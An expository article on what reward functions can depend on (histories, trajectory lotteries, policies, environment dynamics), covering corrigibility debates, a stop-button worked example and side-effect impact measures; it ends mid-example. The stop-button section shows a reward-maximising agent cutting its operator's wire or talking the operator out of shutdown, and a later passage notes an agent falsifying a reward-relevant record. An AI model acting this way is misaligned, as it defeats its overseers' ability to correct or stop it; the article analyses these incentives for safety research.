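# Should rewards be defined over actual histories or over what a policy would lead to?

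## What a reward can depend on

A reward function, or utility function, assigns numbers to an agent's conduct, with higher numbers for better conduct. Designers of artificial agents use these functions to state what they want a system to do, and economists and philosophers use them to describe preferences. Most reward functions in use depend on what actually happened. A designer can also score what would happen if the agent followed a given policy, including in situations that never arise.

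The choice matters for AI safety because several properties that people want from an AI system sound like claims about what would happen. A system that accepts shutdown would stop if its operators pressed the button, whether or not they ever press it. People similarly judge harm by asking how the injured party would have fared otherwise. Discussions of side effects and manipulation use the same kind of language.

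### Agents, policies and histories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and a new state. The boundary between agent and environment need not match that of a physical body. A robot's motors usually count as part of the environment, and so does the computation of its reward, since the agent must not be able to change that at will.

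One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to its base to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue the robot. Searching can run the battery flat only if the battery is low when the search starts.

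A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in every situation it might meet, including those it never meets. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the robot. *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2024), a set of Stanford lecture notes, defines a policy more generally, as assigning a probability to each action after every possible past. A history, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions that occurs in one run, such as "high, search, low, recharge, high". One policy can produce many different histories because chance affects how long the battery lasts. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, and so determines what can happen in the environment.

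Because of chance, the agent cannot simply pick the history it will get. It maximises an expected value instead, an average over the possible histories weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a search on a low battery succeeds nine times in ten and then brings in two cans. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Over a whole run the usual objective is the expected sum

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

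where π is the policy, R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at time t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A more recent survey that shares the textbook's title, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), classes this as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle.

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In an earlier exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they are less committal and ask the reader for clear exceptions to the framework.

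### Five inputs to a score

The narrowest input considered here is the final state. A score that depends only on this is a function f: S → ℝ, which assigns a real number to each state in the set S of possible states. For example, a landlord might score tenants only on whether the flat is clean on the last day of the lease. Two tenants who leave the flat in the same condition get the same score, however they lived in it.

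A score can also depend on the whole history. It is then a function f: Ξ → ℝ, where Ξ is the set of all possible histories. A taxi meter works this way, since two rides between the same addresses can cost different amounts if one went through heavy traffic. A history-based reward is a score that depends only on the history that occurred, and the agent maximises its expected value. Textbook step-by-step rewards are a special case, called Markovian, in which each number depends only on the latest step. Van Roy accepts that a reward could in principle be any function of the history, but adds that computing one becomes impractical as the history grows.

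History-based rewards can express more than a plain sum can. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expectation, 5.5, yet a cautious person might prefer the sure 5. A designer can capture that preference by scoring each history by the square root of its total. The sure option then scores about 2.24, while the gamble averages about 1.66. Each history's score still depends only on that history.

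Other demands concern the trajectory lottery, which is the probability distribution over histories that a policy produces in an environment. A railway's promise that at least nine trains in ten will arrive on time is such a demand, since no single journey keeps or breaks it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) writes a score that depends on the lottery as f(L_π), where L_π is the lottery that policy π produces. The paper builds L_π from the probabilities of each possible opening of zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, which avoids technical trouble with assigning probabilities to infinite sequences. The expected value of a history-based reward is also a function of the lottery, because it is an average of the reward weighted by each history's probability. The railway's promise is a function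 of the lottery too, but it is not an average because it is either kept or broken at a threshold.

Even the lottery doesn't capture the whole policy. Suppose the can-collecting robot starts with a high battery and its policy is to wait whenever the battery is high. Waiting uses no charge, so the battery never becomes low. The policy still has an entry for a low battery, which might be "recharge" or "search". Both versions produce the same histories with the same probabilities, though the one that searches would risk a flat battery if the charge ever dropped. To tell them apart, a score must take the policy itself as input, with type J: Π → ℝ, where Π is the set of policies. As Subramani and colleagues point out, a function of this type can give different values to policies that differ only in states neither will visit. Similarly, a fire inspector can mark down a hotel for a bad evacuation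 plan even if the hotel never has a fire.

Ordinary reward maximisation gives an agent no reason to get its policy right in states it has no chance of reaching. Van Roy distinguishes an optimal policy, which does as well as possible from the actual starting point, from a uniformly optimal one, which does as well as possible from every state. An optimal policy can be arbitrarily bad in the unreachable states.

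The last input is the transition function. Skalse and Abate introduce rewards of the form R(s, a, τ), which depend on the state s, the action a and the transition function τ. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent satisfies it as long as a way back exists, even if the agent never goes back. Whether a way back exists is a fact about the environment. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal, after the philosophers' term for facts about what could or must be so. They illustrate the term with the claim that nothing can travel faster than light, which is stronger than the claim that nothing does. One modal reward in their paper gives the agent 1 for reaching a goal and −1 if it ever enters a state with no route back to the start.

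Here, a policy-level objective is a score for a whole policy that nobody can compute from the actual history alone and that is not just an average of history scores. Examples are the railway's promise, the fire inspector's mark and a rule about keeping a way back. Many such objectives refer to policy-conditional outcomes, which are what would happen if the agent followed a given policy, or under some other stated condition, whether or not it does happen.

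### Byrnes and tailcalled on switching an AI off

The disagreement over which of these inputs safety requires appears in the comments under Steven Byrnes's post *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). An AI is corrigible, in the sense used there, if it lets the designated people correct it or shut it down, without trying to prevent this or bring it about. Such an AI does not disable its off-switch, press it, or persuade anyone else to press it, and if the switch breaks, the AI repairs it.

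Byrnes began by distinguishing preferences about future states from all other preferences. For example, a restaurant customer might repeatedly pay a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. This wastes money if the customer cares only about which pizza ends up on the table, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen. The behaviour is the same in both cases, and only what the preference depends on differs. Byrnes also cited an argument by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that any behaviour can be optimal for some preference once preferences may depend on entire histories.

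Byrnes argued that people's ability to switch an AI off when they want to is a property of histories rather than end states. An AI that cared only about humans ending up in control could disempower them now and restore them much later. A preference that humans remain in control rules this out because it covers the time in between. Byrnes sketched an agent that rates each of its plans on how many paperclips it would eventually produce and on how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control, then combines the two ratings.

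Some commenters doubted that the distinction between states and histories was the important one. One noted that earlier formal work on shutdown had already used histories. In one well-known paper, the utility function took as inputs an action, an observation and a second action, which were everything that happened in the model. Another commenter pointed out that states contain records. If a logbook lists every event, a preference about its final contents is in effect a preference about the history. Byrnes answered that an agent able to alter the logbook would alter it, and that if nobody could alter it, it was more natural to describe the agent as caring about histories.

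A commenter, tailcalled, made a different objection: what people want from an off-switch depends on whether the history *would* contain a shutdown if people wanted it to, rather than whether it does contain one. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Byrnes replied by ranking three outcomes from best to worst: nobody presses the switch, someone presses it and the AI turns off, and someone presses it and the AI stays on. tailcalled answered that each outcome still only describes what happens, including whether the person presses. An AI with these preferences therefore has a reason to influence whether the person presses. The ranking requires only that a press and a shutdown occur together, whereas people probably want their choice to cause the shutdown.

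To make the distinction exact, tailcalled offered a definition. Let u be a score on policies, and let d be the function that takes a policy π to the history it produces when somebody deploys it. The score u is consequentialist if some score v on histories satisfies

u(π) = v(d(π)).

In other words, the resulting history alone determines the score. This use of "consequentialist" is wider than Byrnes's, which covered only preferences about future states. The waiter-baiting customer is a consequentialist under tailcalled's definition but not under Byrnes's. Tailcalled's definition excludes any score that differs between the two versions of the waiting robot, because d maps both to the same history and v(d(π)) is therefore the same for both. The formula treats each policy as producing a single history. If chance plays a part, d has to return a trajectory lottery instead, and the definition must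 then specify whether v can be any function of the lottery or only an average.

tailcalled also saw a loophole. If a history describes everything in the world, it includes the AI's own program, so one could read the policy off the history and every score on policies would count as consequentialist. Byrnes pressed a version of this, imagining a view from outside that marks down any history in which the AI disables its switch or manipulates people. tailcalled conceded that such a score would secure corrigibility without leaving histories behind, but thought it ran into self-reference. Suppose the highest-ranked history is one in which the AI runs a simple program of "cooperate first, then copy the other player". An AI that searches through many strategies and settles on that one is running a different program, so it does not produce the highest-ranked history. tailcalled expected that practical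 systems would model themselves as separate from the rest of the world, which would close the loophole. That is a prediction about how people will build AI systems, and the definition loses much of its force if it turns out wrong.

The exchange did not settle the matter. In a much later comment, Byrnes was somewhat more sceptical of steering an AI by learned concepts such as "the humans remain in control". tailcalled developed the other view in the post *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, which proposes rewarding an AI for a causal connection between what humans want and what happens, rather than for the outcomes themselves.

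### A stop button and four policies

A small example with numbers makes tailcalled's objection concrete. An agent has a task worth 10. With probability 0.2 its operator will want to stop it, and will press a button to do so unless the agent interferes. A stopped agent earns 0. The agent must choose its policy before it learns what the operator wants, and it has four to choose from:

- comply, which means doing the task and stopping if the operator presses the button
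- cut the wire between the button and the agent, at a cost of 1
- talk the operator out of pressing, at a cost of 1
- provoke the operator into pressing, at a cost of 1

Each form of interference always works. Complying earns 10 in the 80% of cases where the operator is content and 0 in the rest, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Cutting the wire or talking the operator out of pressing guarantees that the agent finishes the task, so each earns 10 − 1 = 9. Provoking a press guarantees a stop and earns 0 − 1 = −1. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore interfere with its operator, and is indifferent between cutting the wire and talking the operator out of pressing. *Stop button*, a post by tailcalled, describes the general problem that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, while the designers want an agent that respects the human's choice and has no motive to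 manipulate it.

A natural fix is to penalize the agent whenever the operator presses the button and the agent keeps running. This penalty is history-based because the history records whether that happened. If the penalty is 6, an agent that has cut the wire incurs it in the 20% of cases where the operator presses the button, so its expected reward drops by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

| Policy | Operator wants to stop it (0.2) | Operator is content (0.8) | Expected reward without penalty | Expected reward with penalty |
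|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | stopped | finishes | 8 | 8 |
| Cut the wire | pressed, not stopped | finishes | 9 | 7.8 |
| Talk the operator out of pressing | not pressed, finishes | finishes | 9 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | stopped | stopped | −1 | −1 |

Complying now earns 8, more than the 7.8 from cutting the wire, and any penalty above 5 makes complying the better of the two. But talking the operator out of pressing still earns 9 and is now the single best policy. A larger penalty does not help, because an agent that prevents the press never incurs it. Once the penalty exceeds 10, the rewards rank the three outcomes in the order Byrnes proposed, with no press at the top and an ignored press at the bottom, but persuasion is still the best policy.

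The penalty for ignoring a press removes the incentive to cut the wire but leaves the incentive to manipulate the operator. The agent's manipulative talk is also an event in the history, so a designer who could reliably recognise it could penalise it separately. Another option is to leave the operator's actual presses out of the score and evaluate the policy under stipulated settings of the button. Provoking a press is unattractive here only because a stopped agent receives no reward, which would change if the designer rewarded the agent for stopping.

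## What each kind of reward can and cannot express

### Why a best policy is not enough

Rohin Shah observed in 2018 that any behaviour can be optimal for some preference over histories. Suppose a policy picks one definite action in every situation, and a history scores 1 if every action in it matches the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always scores 1, and no other agent can do better. A robot that only ever twitches its arm therefore maximises the score that rewards twitching. So an observer cannot conclude from behaviour alone that an agent with preferences over histories is failing to satisfy them.

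The same construction works for the stop button. A designer can give a reward of 1 to every history in which the agent leaves the wire and the operator alone and stops if the operator presses the button, and 0 to every other history. Complying is then the best of the four policies. If a task only specified which policy is best, history-based rewards could express almost any safety property, and there would be little reason to consider any other kind.

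Even a step-by-step (Markovian) reward can make any policy with one fixed action per state optimal. Skalse and Abate do this by giving 0 for the action the designer wants in each state and −1 for every other action. They also work out which sets of policies can be the optimal ones under a Markovian reward. The designer must be able to list the permitted actions for each state, and every policy that keeps to the list must count as equally good. The instruction "always go in the same direction" fails this condition. It allows going north everywhere or east everywhere, so the list must permit both actions in every state, but then a policy that goes north in some states and east in others also counts as optimal. A Markovian reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would earn just as much.

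A reward has to rank imperfect policies as well as identify the best one, because training often does not find the best one. Skalse and Abate give the example of robotics, where finding the best policy overall is typically not feasible. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

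Abel and colleagues consider a designer who has a task in mind and a learner who maximises reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markovian reward can convey to the learner. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. They used the algorithm to test random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, so the failures are not confined to contrived cases. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

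Later work mostly defines a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task if expected reward puts the policies in that order. A reward can rank the right policy first even if it misorders the others, so a proof that no reward expresses a ranking does not prove that an agent will misbehave. In the stop-button example, adding a large enough penalty for persuasion to the penalty for ignoring a press makes complying rank first, regardless of how the other three policies are ordered.

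### Comparing seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues use this standard to compare 17 formalisms, or ways of writing down an objective. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can express every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The environments have finitely many states and actions, and the policies choose actions based only on the current state.

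The formalisms cannot all be ranked from least to most expressive, because five of the more practical ones can each express a task that the other four cannot. One of the five, linear temporal logic, gives a history a score of 1 if a statement such as "the door eventually opens" is true of it, and 0 otherwise. Another, the reward machine, switches between reward functions as events occur. A long-run average reward, unlike a discounted sum, ignores anything that happens only at the beginning.

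Four of the more general kinds of objective can be ordered from least to most expressive: Markovian rewards, functions of histories, functions of trajectory lotteries and functions of policies. Each kind after the first can express everything the previous kind can, plus at least one task that the previous kind cannot. For example, a function of histories can reproduce a Markovian reward by adding up the rewards from each step, and a function of trajectory lotteries can reproduce a function of histories by averaging its score over histories.

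### From single steps to whole histories

Suppose a night guard walks back and forth between an east gate and a west gate and is equally likely to start at either. At each gate, the guard either tests the lock or checks the camera. The manager wants the lock tested at one gate and the camera checked at the other, but does not mind which gate gets which. This is a version of a task that Abel and colleagues devised and Subramani and colleagues adapted.

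No step-by-step reward can express the manager's ranking. The manager ranks testing the lock in the east and checking the camera in the west above testing the lock at both gates. Those two policies differ only at the west gate, so a camera check there must earn more than a lock test. But the manager also ranks checking the camera in the east and testing the lock in the west above checking the camera at both gates, so a lock test at the west gate must earn more than a camera check, which is a contradiction. A history-based reward can express the ranking by giving 1 to every history in which the guard alternates between the two jobs.

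Caution about risk is another example. Scoring each history by the square root of its total made the sure 5 better than the gamble on 11. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can have totals equal to the square roots of another Markovian reward's totals, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the original reward is not trivial. If two Markovian rewards rank all histories the same way, one total must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, a designer with detailed knowledge could build a step-by-step reward that produces the square-root totals, but it would not work in other environments.

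Rewards for single steps can in principle reproduce any history-based reward if we apply an arbitrary function to each history's discounted total before averaging over histories. Subramani and colleagues prove this by choosing the rewards and the discount factor so that every history has a different total, much as a string of digits can record a sequence of events. The function can then recover the history from its total. With ten possible transitions the discount factor must be below 0.1, and the totals need unlimited precision, so the proof does not give designers a practical recipe.

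### From histories to lotteries

No history-based reward can express the railway's promise that at least nine trains in ten will arrive on time. Let v be the score of a history in which a train is on time and w the score of one in which it is late. Always being on time keeps the promise and always being late breaks it, so v must be greater than w. But being on time 95% of the time also keeps the promise, so it must score the same as always being on time. That requires v = 0.95v + 0.05w, which is true only if v = w. Subramani and colleagues give a proof of the same form, with a threshold of one half.

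A designer might also want an agent with two equally good routes to settle on one of them rather than choose at random. No history-based reward can express this preference either, because the expected reward of choosing at random is a weighted average of the two routes' expected rewards, so it can never be lower than both.

This extra expressive power may not be worth having. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes comes from averaging some utility function exactly when it satisfies certain axioms. One of them, independence, requires that someone who prefers lottery L to lottery M still has that preference after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. The railway's promise breaks this axiom. "Always on time" ranks above "always late", but if each is mixed with a 95% share of "always on time",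 the results are "always on time" and "on time 95% of the time", which rank equally under the promise. Subramani and colleagues point out that, when only finitely many histories are possible, every ranking of lotteries that history-based rewards cannot express breaks independence or another axiom, continuity. They acknowledge that someone who accepts the axioms might see little to gain from more expressive kinds of reward.

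That argument assumes that a policy should be judged only by its trajectory lottery. It counts against the railway's promise, but it doesn't apply to a preference about what an agent would do in a situation that never arises.

### From lotteries to policies

The two versions of the waiting can-collector differ only in what they would do with a low battery, which neither ever has. No function of the lottery can give them different values, because they produce the same lottery. The probability of the first few steps of a history is the probability of the starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action taken and the environment's probability for each change of state. The policy's action probabilities for a low battery matter only in histories that reach a low battery, and those histories already have probability zero, so changing those action probabilities doesn't change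 the lottery.

History-based and Markovian rewards cannot distinguish the two versions either, because their expected values are averages over the lottery. Of the four kinds of objective, only a function of policies can rank one policy above another when they differ only in states neither reaches.

Abel and colleagues use a case like this as their first example of an inexpressible task, but find the either-or task more interesting. They also note that Silviu Pitis's axioms for sequential decisions explicitly rule out preferences between such policies. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about what happens, but less so for an off-switch or an evacuation plan, which are meant to cover events that may never happen.

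A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the environment. If the can-collector occasionally starts with a low battery, some histories will include what it does in that state, and an ordinary reward can penalise a bad choice. But the reward then scores the robot in a different environment from the original, where it always starts with a full charge.

Functions that give each policy a single real number also cannot express every ranking of policies. Suppose a designer wants to compare agents first by the probability that they obey a stop command, and by usefulness only if they tie. No such function can express this ranking if both quantities vary continuously. It would need a separate interval of numbers for each level of obedience, to represent differences in usefulness. Each interval would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels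 of obedience but only countably many fractions. Subramani and colleagues prove this for rankings that compare one expected reward first and use a second to break ties. Such a task can still be learnable, and Skalse and Abate cite an existing algorithm for maximising several rewards in strict order of priority.

### Tasks about what remains possible

Staying able to return to the start is a modal task, which depends on the transition function τ. Skalse and Abate ask when an ordinary reward R(s, a) can rank policies in the same order as a modal reward R(s, a, τ). Their answer has two parts:

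- For any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the same ranking.
- No single ordinary reward gives the same ranking in every environment, unless the modal reward is vacuous.

A modal reward is vacuous if a single ordinary reward matches its ranking of policies under every transition function τ. In that case, the modal reward's dependence on τ makes no real difference.

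Both parts of the theorem have very short proofs. For one part, fixing the environment makes τ a constant, so R(s, a, τ) is already an ordinary function of s and a. The other part follows directly from the definition of "vacuous". The theorem therefore mostly organises the problem, and how much it shows depends on whether interesting modal tasks are in fact not vacuous. It also covers only Markovian rewards, which leaves open whether a reward that depends on the whole history could do better.

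We can answer both questions with a small example. An agent can sail to island X or island Y. In environment 1 a ferry home runs only from X, and in environment 2 it runs only from Y. If the agent asks for a ferry where none runs, it stays where it is. Under one policy, the agent sails to X and waits there forever without asking for a ferry. Under another, it does the same at Y.

| | Sail to X and wait | Sail to Y and wait |
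|---|---|---|
| History in environment 1 | start, X, X, X, … | start, Y, Y, Y, … |
| History in environment 2 | start, X, X, X, … | start, Y, Y, Y, … |
| Can it return in environment 1? | yes | no |
| Can it return in environment 2? | no | yes |

Each policy produces the same history in both environments. Under any history-based reward, a policy's value is therefore the same in both environments, and so is the ranking of the X and Y policies. "Stay able to return" requires X to rank above Y in environment 1 and below Y in environment 2, so no history-based reward can express it, however complicated the reward is.

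A score over trajectory lotteries cannot distinguish the two environments either, because each policy produces the same single history with certainty in both. A score that takes only the policy as input also fails, since the policies are the same. The score needs information about the environment as well. This can be the transition function itself or a policy-conditional outcome, in this case where the agent would end up if it asked for a ferry.

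Abel and colleagues had already found tasks that a Markovian reward can express in each of several environments, but that no single reward can express in all of them. They concluded that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will be in. If Alice can supply a finite list of possible environments, their algorithm can still search for one reward that works in all of them.

### One objective per environment, or one for all

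The island example is compatible with the ladder, where functions of policies can express everything that the three lower kinds can and more, because the two make different assumptions about whether the objective can change with the environment. Subramani and colleagues let the designer write a new objective for each environment, so even a history-based reward can handle the islands, by favouring histories that end at X in environment 1 and histories that end at Y in environment 2. Skalse and Abate's theorem applies when the objective stays fixed while the environment varies.

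Rewriting the objective for a particular environment does not help with the waiting robot, because its two versions produce the same lottery over histories in that environment, and no history-based reward can distinguish them. History-based rewards cannot express preferences about unreached states, whether they are written for one environment or must work in several. They can express a preference for being able to return, but not when the same reward must work in several environments.

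The second limit matters more when the designer knows less about the environment. For the return task, an ordinary reward requires the designer to work out by hand every state from which the start is reachable. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they do not know in detail. The objection is weaker for a board game or a closed factory cell, where the designer knows the rules, than for a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in the real world. If the simulator makes accidents look less likely than they are, an instruction to avoid states from which an accident could quickly follow may work better than an instruction to avoid accidents. For a similar reason, Skalse and Abate regard penalties for side effects as a natural use of modal rewards.

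Their paper also sketches how an agent might learn a modal task without being given the transition function. Alongside its main task, the agent learns how well it could do at one or more other tasks if it tried. For the return task, the side task pays 1 for entering the start state, with a discount factor close to 1. Let V(s′) be the most the agent could earn on the side task from its next state s′. The agent's payment for a step is then

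R(s, a, s′) × tanh(V(s′)),

where R is the reward for the main task. The function tanh turns 0 into 0 and large values into nearly 1, so the agent earns nothing for entering a state from which it cannot get home.

The instruction "never enter a state from which it is possible to quickly enter an ..." can be expressed using a side task that gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state. The agent receives R minus the value of that side task. Skalse and Abate suggest a discount factor of 0.7. If entering an unsafe state ends the run, the deduction is 1 when the unsafe state is one action away, 0.49 when it is three actions away and about 0.04 when it is ten away.

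The agent does not have to pursue the side tasks, because Q-learning, a standard method, can estimate the value of the best available behaviour while the agent does something else, provided it keeps exploring. That condition could be hard to meet, since an agent busy with its main task may neglect the parts of the environment where it would find out whether it can get home. Skalse and Abate did not implement the method, and they note that it arguably leaves out one instruction close to the shutdown problem, to stay out of any state in which feedback could not reach the agent. That instruction makes sense only if someone else sends the feedback.

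### Requirements on sets of runs

Computer scientists who check programs against specifications draw a similar distinction. Linear temporal logic describes what happens along a single run of a program. Computation tree logic can also describe branching possibilities, such as "from here, some run leads back to the start". Skalse and Abate therefore count many statements in computation tree logic as modal in their sense, but none in linear temporal logic.

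Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty in 2008 for a requirement on a whole set of runs. A common example is the requirement that a program not leak a password. An engineer cannot check this from a single run, and has to compare runs that differ only in the password to see whether an outsider would notice any difference.

Requiring the operator's choice to cause the shutdown has the same form, except that here the runs should differ. In the stop-button example, only the complying agent stops when the operator wants it to and finishes when the operator is content. Compliance therefore meets the requirement that the result vary with what the operator originally wanted, while persuasion and wire-cutting both fail it.

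What a hyperproperty can distinguish depends on which runs are in the set. If the set contains only the runs that a policy actually produces, a hyperproperty still cannot distinguish the two versions of the waiting robot, but it can if the set also includes runs that start with a low battery. For the islands, the set must contain every run that the environment allows, whatever the agent does. In environment 1, some of those runs go to X and then home, but none go to Y and then home.

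### Writing counterfactuals into the history

All of these impossibility results assume that a history contains only states and actions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also allows outcomes to include facts about the past, such as which options an agent abandoned or whether it took the default action. A designer could also add counterfactual facts. If every history that ends at island X recorded whether a ferry was available, the histories in the two environments would differ, and a history-based reward could favour the ones with a ferry. In the stop-button example, if the history recorded what the operator originally wanted, a history-based reward could give 1 whenever the result matched that wish. Complying would earn 1 on average, cutting the wire or persuading the operator 0.8, and provoking a press 0.2.

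This objection is mathematically correct. If a designer attaches the policy and the transition function to every history, any score on policies and environments becomes a score on histories. But this result is as uninformative as Shah's. If a history can contain anything, every objective is history-based, so knowing that a reward is history-based doesn't help us determine which policies it can distinguish.

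The cases also differ in how somebody would obtain the extra facts. A log can record events, such as the agent turning down a ferry ticket, but not whether the ferry would have reached home. Somebody has to work that out from a timetable or by trying the journey. The operator's original wish is a fact about the operator's mind. If the agent starts talking to the operator before anyone has recorded that wish, what the operator says afterwards may no longer be reliable evidence of it.

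tailcalled's reply to this kind of objection, that a history containing the AI's own program leads to self-reference, has some force against attaching the policy to the history, but less than it first appears. The difficulty arises if the score depends on how the program works inside. If the score depends only on what the AI would do in each situation, an AI that searches for a strategy and then follows it can do as well as one with the strategy built in. tailcalled accepted that, for the preferences people would realistically write down, the exact algorithm probably does not matter.

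The reply does not apply to attaching facts about the environment. A ferry timetable, for example, does not refer to the agent's program, so there is no self-reference. The difficulty is a practical one. If a reward depends on a note saying "a ferry was available", the note must be accurate, and the designer needs a model of the environment, or experiments in it, to write it correctly. An agent that can write the note itself has a reason to write that a ferry was available whether or not there was one.

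## Penalising lost options: impact measures

In AI safety, a side effect is an unnecessary change that an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that has to carry a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box and a vase stands on the shortest route, the agent will walk into the vase.

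The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then also have to think of the carpet, the cat and everything else in the room. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in 1969, the frame problem of how to state everything that an action does not change. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal reason to doubt that any practical list will be long enough. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the designer specifies the proxy with an astronomical number of bits.

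Impact measures are penalties that discourage side effects in general, so that nobody has to list them. The three measures described here work by using the loss of options as a sign of damage, since damage usually removes options. For example, an agent that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it later. A ban on all irreversible actions would be too strict, because it would stop the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. If the penalty is the right size, the agent walks around the vase but still breaks the eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

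What an agent could still do is a fact about the environment, so these penalties are modal tasks in Skalse and Abate's sense.

### Three formulas

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, compares the agent's state with a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The agent's total reward for a step is

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

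where r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state the agent actually reaches, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The deviation d is

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x, is the expected value of γᵣᴺ, where γᵣ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps the best route from x to y takes. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only losses of reachability, and dividing by |S| averages over all states. If γᵣ = 1 and chance plays no part, d is the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach now.

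Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ, which can be random. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn under Rᵢ if it took action a now and pursued Rᵢ from then on. The agent maximises

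R(s, a) − λ PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the task reward, λ is the weight of the penalty, and SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) removes the effect of the units in which the auxiliary rewards come. Suppose an agent that does nothing could earn 6 on one auxiliary goal and 4 on another. An action that changes these to 7 and 1 has a penalty of 1 + 3 = 4 and costs the agent 0.4λ.

The third measure comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They assume that the agent may have to do another task in the same environment afterwards, and pay it a bonus for staying able to do so:

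β D(s_T) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s_T, s′_T).

F(i) is the probability of future task i, which is to reach some goal state. D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the method treats 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends at any step. If the environment is deterministic, Vᵢ = γ^max(n, n′), where n is the number of steps to the goal from the agent's actual state s_T and n′ is the number from the baseline state s′_T.

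Suppose γ = 0.9 and the goal is five steps from the baseline state. An agent seven steps from the goal gets 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, which rises to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 at five steps and stays there if the agent moves closer. If the goal is unreachable from the baseline state, the agent gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to rescue options that would have disappeared anyway. In a deterministic environment, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, because the two differ only by an amount the agent cannot influence.

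All three formulas combine something that happens with something that would happen under a policy the agent is not following:

| Measure | Actual | Conditional on a policy not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | the current state | the baseline state, and how quickly the agent could reach every other state from each of the two |
| Attainable utility preservation | the current state and action | the result of doing nothing, and what the agent could earn by pursuing each auxiliary goal |
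| Future tasks | the current state | the state after doing nothing since the start, and how quickly the agent could finish each future task |

None of the conditional quantities depends on how the agent's own policy would act in situations the agent never encounters. The two versions of the waiting can-collector therefore get the same penalty. But the formulas depend on the transition function, so unlike a history-based reward, they can distinguish the two environments in the island example.

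### Choosing a baseline

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two conveyor belts, one carrying sushi to a customer and the other carrying a vase towards a drop. We can put both the sushi and the vase on one belt. If the agent does nothing, the customer eats the sushi, the vase falls and breaks, and the run continues for ten more steps. The agent earns 10 for taking the vase off the belt, and it can put the vase back afterwards.

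The agent has two auxiliary goals, using the vase and using the sushi. Each has a value of 1 while the object exists and 0 once it is gone. At each of the last ten steps, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 for every value that differs from the baseline, so a difference that lasts through all ten steps leads to a total penalty of 5.

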